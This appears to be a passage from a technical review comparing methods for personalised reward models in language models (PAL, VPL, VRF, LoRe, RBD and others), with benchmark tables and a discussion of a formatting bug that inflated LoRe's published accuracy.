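*PAL* (2024) learns a few prototype users. Each prototype is a point on a map of possible answers, and each real user has an ideal point that is a weighted average of the prototypes. In the simplest version, a user prefers whichever answer is closer to their ideal point, as in Jamieson and Nowak's model, except that PAL also learns the map. Averaging limits which users PAL can represent. If one prototype's ideal answer is 100 words long and another's is 300, averaging them can represent a user who prefers 200 words but not one who prefers 500. In a second version, the ideal point depends on the prompt. Bose and colleagues point out that this version is a special case of their formula.

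VPL, from *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), uses one network to infer a hidden variable for each user, a list of numbers that summarises their comparisons. A second network scores an answer from the answer's vector and this list. The score does not have to be a weighted sum, so VPL can represent more kinds of taste than LoRe. It also needs no fitting for a new user, because the first network produces the summary in a single pass. But when comparisons are scarce, that network may learn to give nearly everyone the same summary. Bose and colleagues found that VPL's summaries barely changed as new users made more comparisons.

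Like LoRe, PReF models a user's reward as a weighted sum of shared rewards, but it also chooses which questions to ask a new user. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* reports that about ten answers are enough to infer a user's reward.

Variational Reward Factorization (VRF) also mixes shared rewards, and it measures the uncertainty about each user's tastes. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that turns each comparison into a bell curve over possible tastes. VRF multiplies a user's curves together, so narrower curves have more influence, much as the more precise estimate did in Kim and colleagues' model.

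Each shared reward in VRF has a bell curve too, and for each user, VRF gives more weight to the rewards whose curves have a similar centre and width to the user's own. VRF also moves its prediction towards 50 percent when the shared rewards disagree about a pair. Suppose two rewards have equal weight, and one scores answer A 3 points above answer B while the other scores it 1 point below. The average lead is 1 point, which the Bradley–Terry formula would turn into a 73 percent chance of choosing A, but VRF predicts 65 percent.

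### Accuracy on new users

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on three datasets, which Lee and colleagues later reused. PersonalLLM has 10,402 prompts with eight answers each, but its users are simulated. Ten existing reward models score every answer, and each user combines the ten scores with their own weights. The user always prefers the answer with the highest combined score to the one with the lowest. These users therefore have exactly the kind of reward that LoRe assumes. The other two datasets contain real people's judgements. In TL;DR, paid workers chose between summaries of Reddit posts. PRISM's pairs come from its participants' ratings.

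The amount of data per person varies widely. In the experiments by Bose and colleagues, a new user supplied 9 comparisons on PersonalLLM, 50 on TL;DR and an average of 3.87 on PRISM.

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on a small language model (0.6 billion parameters). The table shows the percentage of new users' choices that each method predicted correctly. The PersonalLLM column uses the most diverse set of simulated users, and the TL;DR column uses 150 comparisons from each existing user.

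| Method | PersonalLLM (simulated) | TL;DR | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | 90.5 | 60.4 | 60.2 |
| VPL | 86.9 | 56.7 | 58.8 |
| PAL | 89.3 | 60.6 | 60.8 |
| LoRe | 88.6 | 61.0 | 59.7 |
| VRF | 95.1 | 62.4 | 61.6 |

VPL, PAL and LoRe all did worse than the unpersonalised reward on PersonalLLM, and only PAL beat it on PRISM, by less than a point. PReF correctly predicted 94.4 percent of choices by existing PersonalLLM users but 81.1 percent of those by new users, a sign of overfitting. VRF beat the unpersonalised reward on every dataset, by 4.6 points with simulated users but only 2.0 on TL;DR and 1.4 on PRISM.

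Lee and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons from each new PRISM user between 1 and 9. VRF was the most accurate method throughout, and its lead over PAL was largest, at 1.9 percent, when users had given a single comparison. One comparison reveals so little about a person that much of this lead probably comes from better shared rewards rather than from what VRF learned about the user. VRF's clearest benefit on PRISM was more accurate probabilities, which differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the unpersonalised reward.

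Earlier papers reported much larger gains. Chen and colleagues' 2025 version of *PAL* reports that the method is 36 percent more accurate for new TL;DR users than the previous best method. In the table above, PAL is only 0.2 points ahead of the unpersonalised reward for these users. The two comparisons use different baselines. A personalised method can do worse than one reward for everyone, so beating another personalised method does not show that personalisation helped.

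Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted 71.0 percent of new PRISM users' choices, compared with 61.0 percent for one shared reward. This result is unreliable because, as Eldagla and colleagues found, the released code wrote each winning answer as ordinary text but each losing answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. A learner could therefore pick the winner from the punctuation alone. When they corrected the formatting, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98 percent to about 59 percent, no better than the pretrained reward model it starts from. Based on correspondence with LoRe's creators, they attribute the inflated published figures to this bug. It is unclear how much the bug affected the results on each dataset.

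### What users share and where they differ

Eldagla and colleagues designed their own method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), to separate shared preferences from individual ones. It splits each user's weights into two parts:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

All users share the weights w̄, and δ_u is the difference between user u's weights and w̄. Either can include negative weights. Setting every δ_u to zero gives all users the same reward, and the resulting change in accuracy measures how much the δ_u terms contribute.

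On 200 users from Community Alignment, who had supplied a median of 225 comparisons each, RBD predicted about 67 percent of held-back choices and LoRe about 61 percent, while the pretrained reward model predicted 64 percent without any training on these users. LoRe had fitted 99.5 percent of its roughly 27,000 training comparisons. V contains 32,768 numbers when K is 8, which is more than the number of comparisons, so LoRe could easily memorise them.

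RBD's advantage came entirely from the shared part. Removing every individual part δ_u changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The individual parts still did not help without the penalty that kept them small, or among the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons. The next table shows the accuracy for 60 new users.

| Comparisons from each new user | Shared part only | With individual weights |
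|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The losses with 5 and 10 comparisons are about as large as the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence that individual weights did harm. But the weights showed no sign of helping, even after 50 answers. On PRISM, too, Eldagla and colleagues found that a reward fitted to one user predicted that user's choices no better than one fitted to somebody else.

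A method that cannot detect individual preferences would also produce these results, so the team ran two checks. For each simulated user, the user's own reward was on average 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's. The team then altered PRISM's answer vectors so that two groups of users had opposite preferences along one direction. With about 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent. RBD can therefore find strong individual differences in a dataset of this size.

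These checks do not rule out weaker or more complicated differences. They also cannot show whether the original vectors contained the relevant information, because the researchers added the signal to those vectors. The vectors came from a reward model that gives everyone the same score, and its training may have removed features that matter only to some people. VRF retrains the whole language model, which might explain why it gained slightly on PRISM. The pairs may also be part of the problem, since Zhang and colleagues found that replies from different language models often do not differ on the values people disagree about.

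To find out what the shared part of RBD rewards, the team had a Claude model write pairs of texts that differed in one quality, such as confidence. They averaged the differences between the paired texts' vectors to get a direction for each quality, then compared it with the shared direction. The shared direction favoured confidence, helpfulness, fluency, diversity and formatting, beyond what it had in common with the pretrained reward model. The similarities were small. The highest cosine was 0.08, where 1 means identical directions, although the cosine between two random vectors with this many dimensions would typically be only about 0.016 away from zero. When a different Claude model wrote the pairs for repetition, the direction for that quality reversed.

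Even the shared preferences may be specific to a dataset. The shared direction learned from PRISM predicted 59.8 percent of choices in Community Alignment, while the pretrained reward model predicted 63.6 percent. Within Community Alignment, the directions learned from two separate halves of the users had a cosine similarity of only 0.37 but predicted choices almost equally well. Different rewards can therefore fit the same preferences, so a developer should be cautious about treating one of them as a description of what people want.

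### Using a profile instead of comparisons

Many services know something about a user before asking for any comparisons. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, use this information to choose the best of 64 answers written by a language model. Their ranking model is a small network that takes three vectors from the language model, one each for the request, a profile of the user and a candidate answer. They call it "factorized" because it separates scoring the answer from understanding the text, which the language model has already done.

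They compared it with personalised reward models on the task of explaining why a product or place suits a particular customer. The language model received a summary of the customer, and the reference answer was the customer's own explanation in the style of a review. The score, ROUGE-L, ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the reference's word sequence appears in the chosen answer.

The ranking model learned from the ROUGE-L scores of candidate answers and needed no labelled pairs from the customer. The other methods received pairs based on up to eight of the customer's earlier reviews. A program, not a person, labelled the answer with the higher ROUGE-L score in each pair as the winner.

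| Method | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking model, no labelled pairs | 0.264 | 0.191 | 0.169 |
| VPL | 0.263 | 0.192 | 0.170 |
| PAL | 0.260 | 0.190 | 0.161 |
| PReF | 0.260 | 0.179 | 0.153 |
| LoRe | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| GPO | 0.269 | 0.196 | 0.174 |

The ranking model matched VPL, the best of the four methods that describe each user by a vector or a set of weights. GPO, which learns across many users how to predict preferences from a few labelled examples, scored about 0.005 higher than the ranking model on each dataset. The method from *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) did little better than picking at random. It has a language model write a description of the user from the labelled pairs and then judge answers using that description.

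Ma and colleagues then gave each customer another customer's fitted weights or labelled examples, which changed the trained methods' scores by at most 0.0008. These methods had therefore learned almost nothing about individual customers from the pairs, so even GPO's lead must have come mostly from something else, such as better general knowledge of what makes a good explanation.

One reason is that the language model already had the customer's summary when it generated the 64 candidates, so all of them were tailored to that person before any method ranked them. Real choices might also reveal tastes that word overlap misses. The experiment suggests that labelled pairs add little when a system already has a good profile, but it doesn't show how much they would help for a user with no history, whose profile would be empty. A good profile also requires information from the user, and eight written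 reviews contain far more than the eight bits that eight comparisons could provide.
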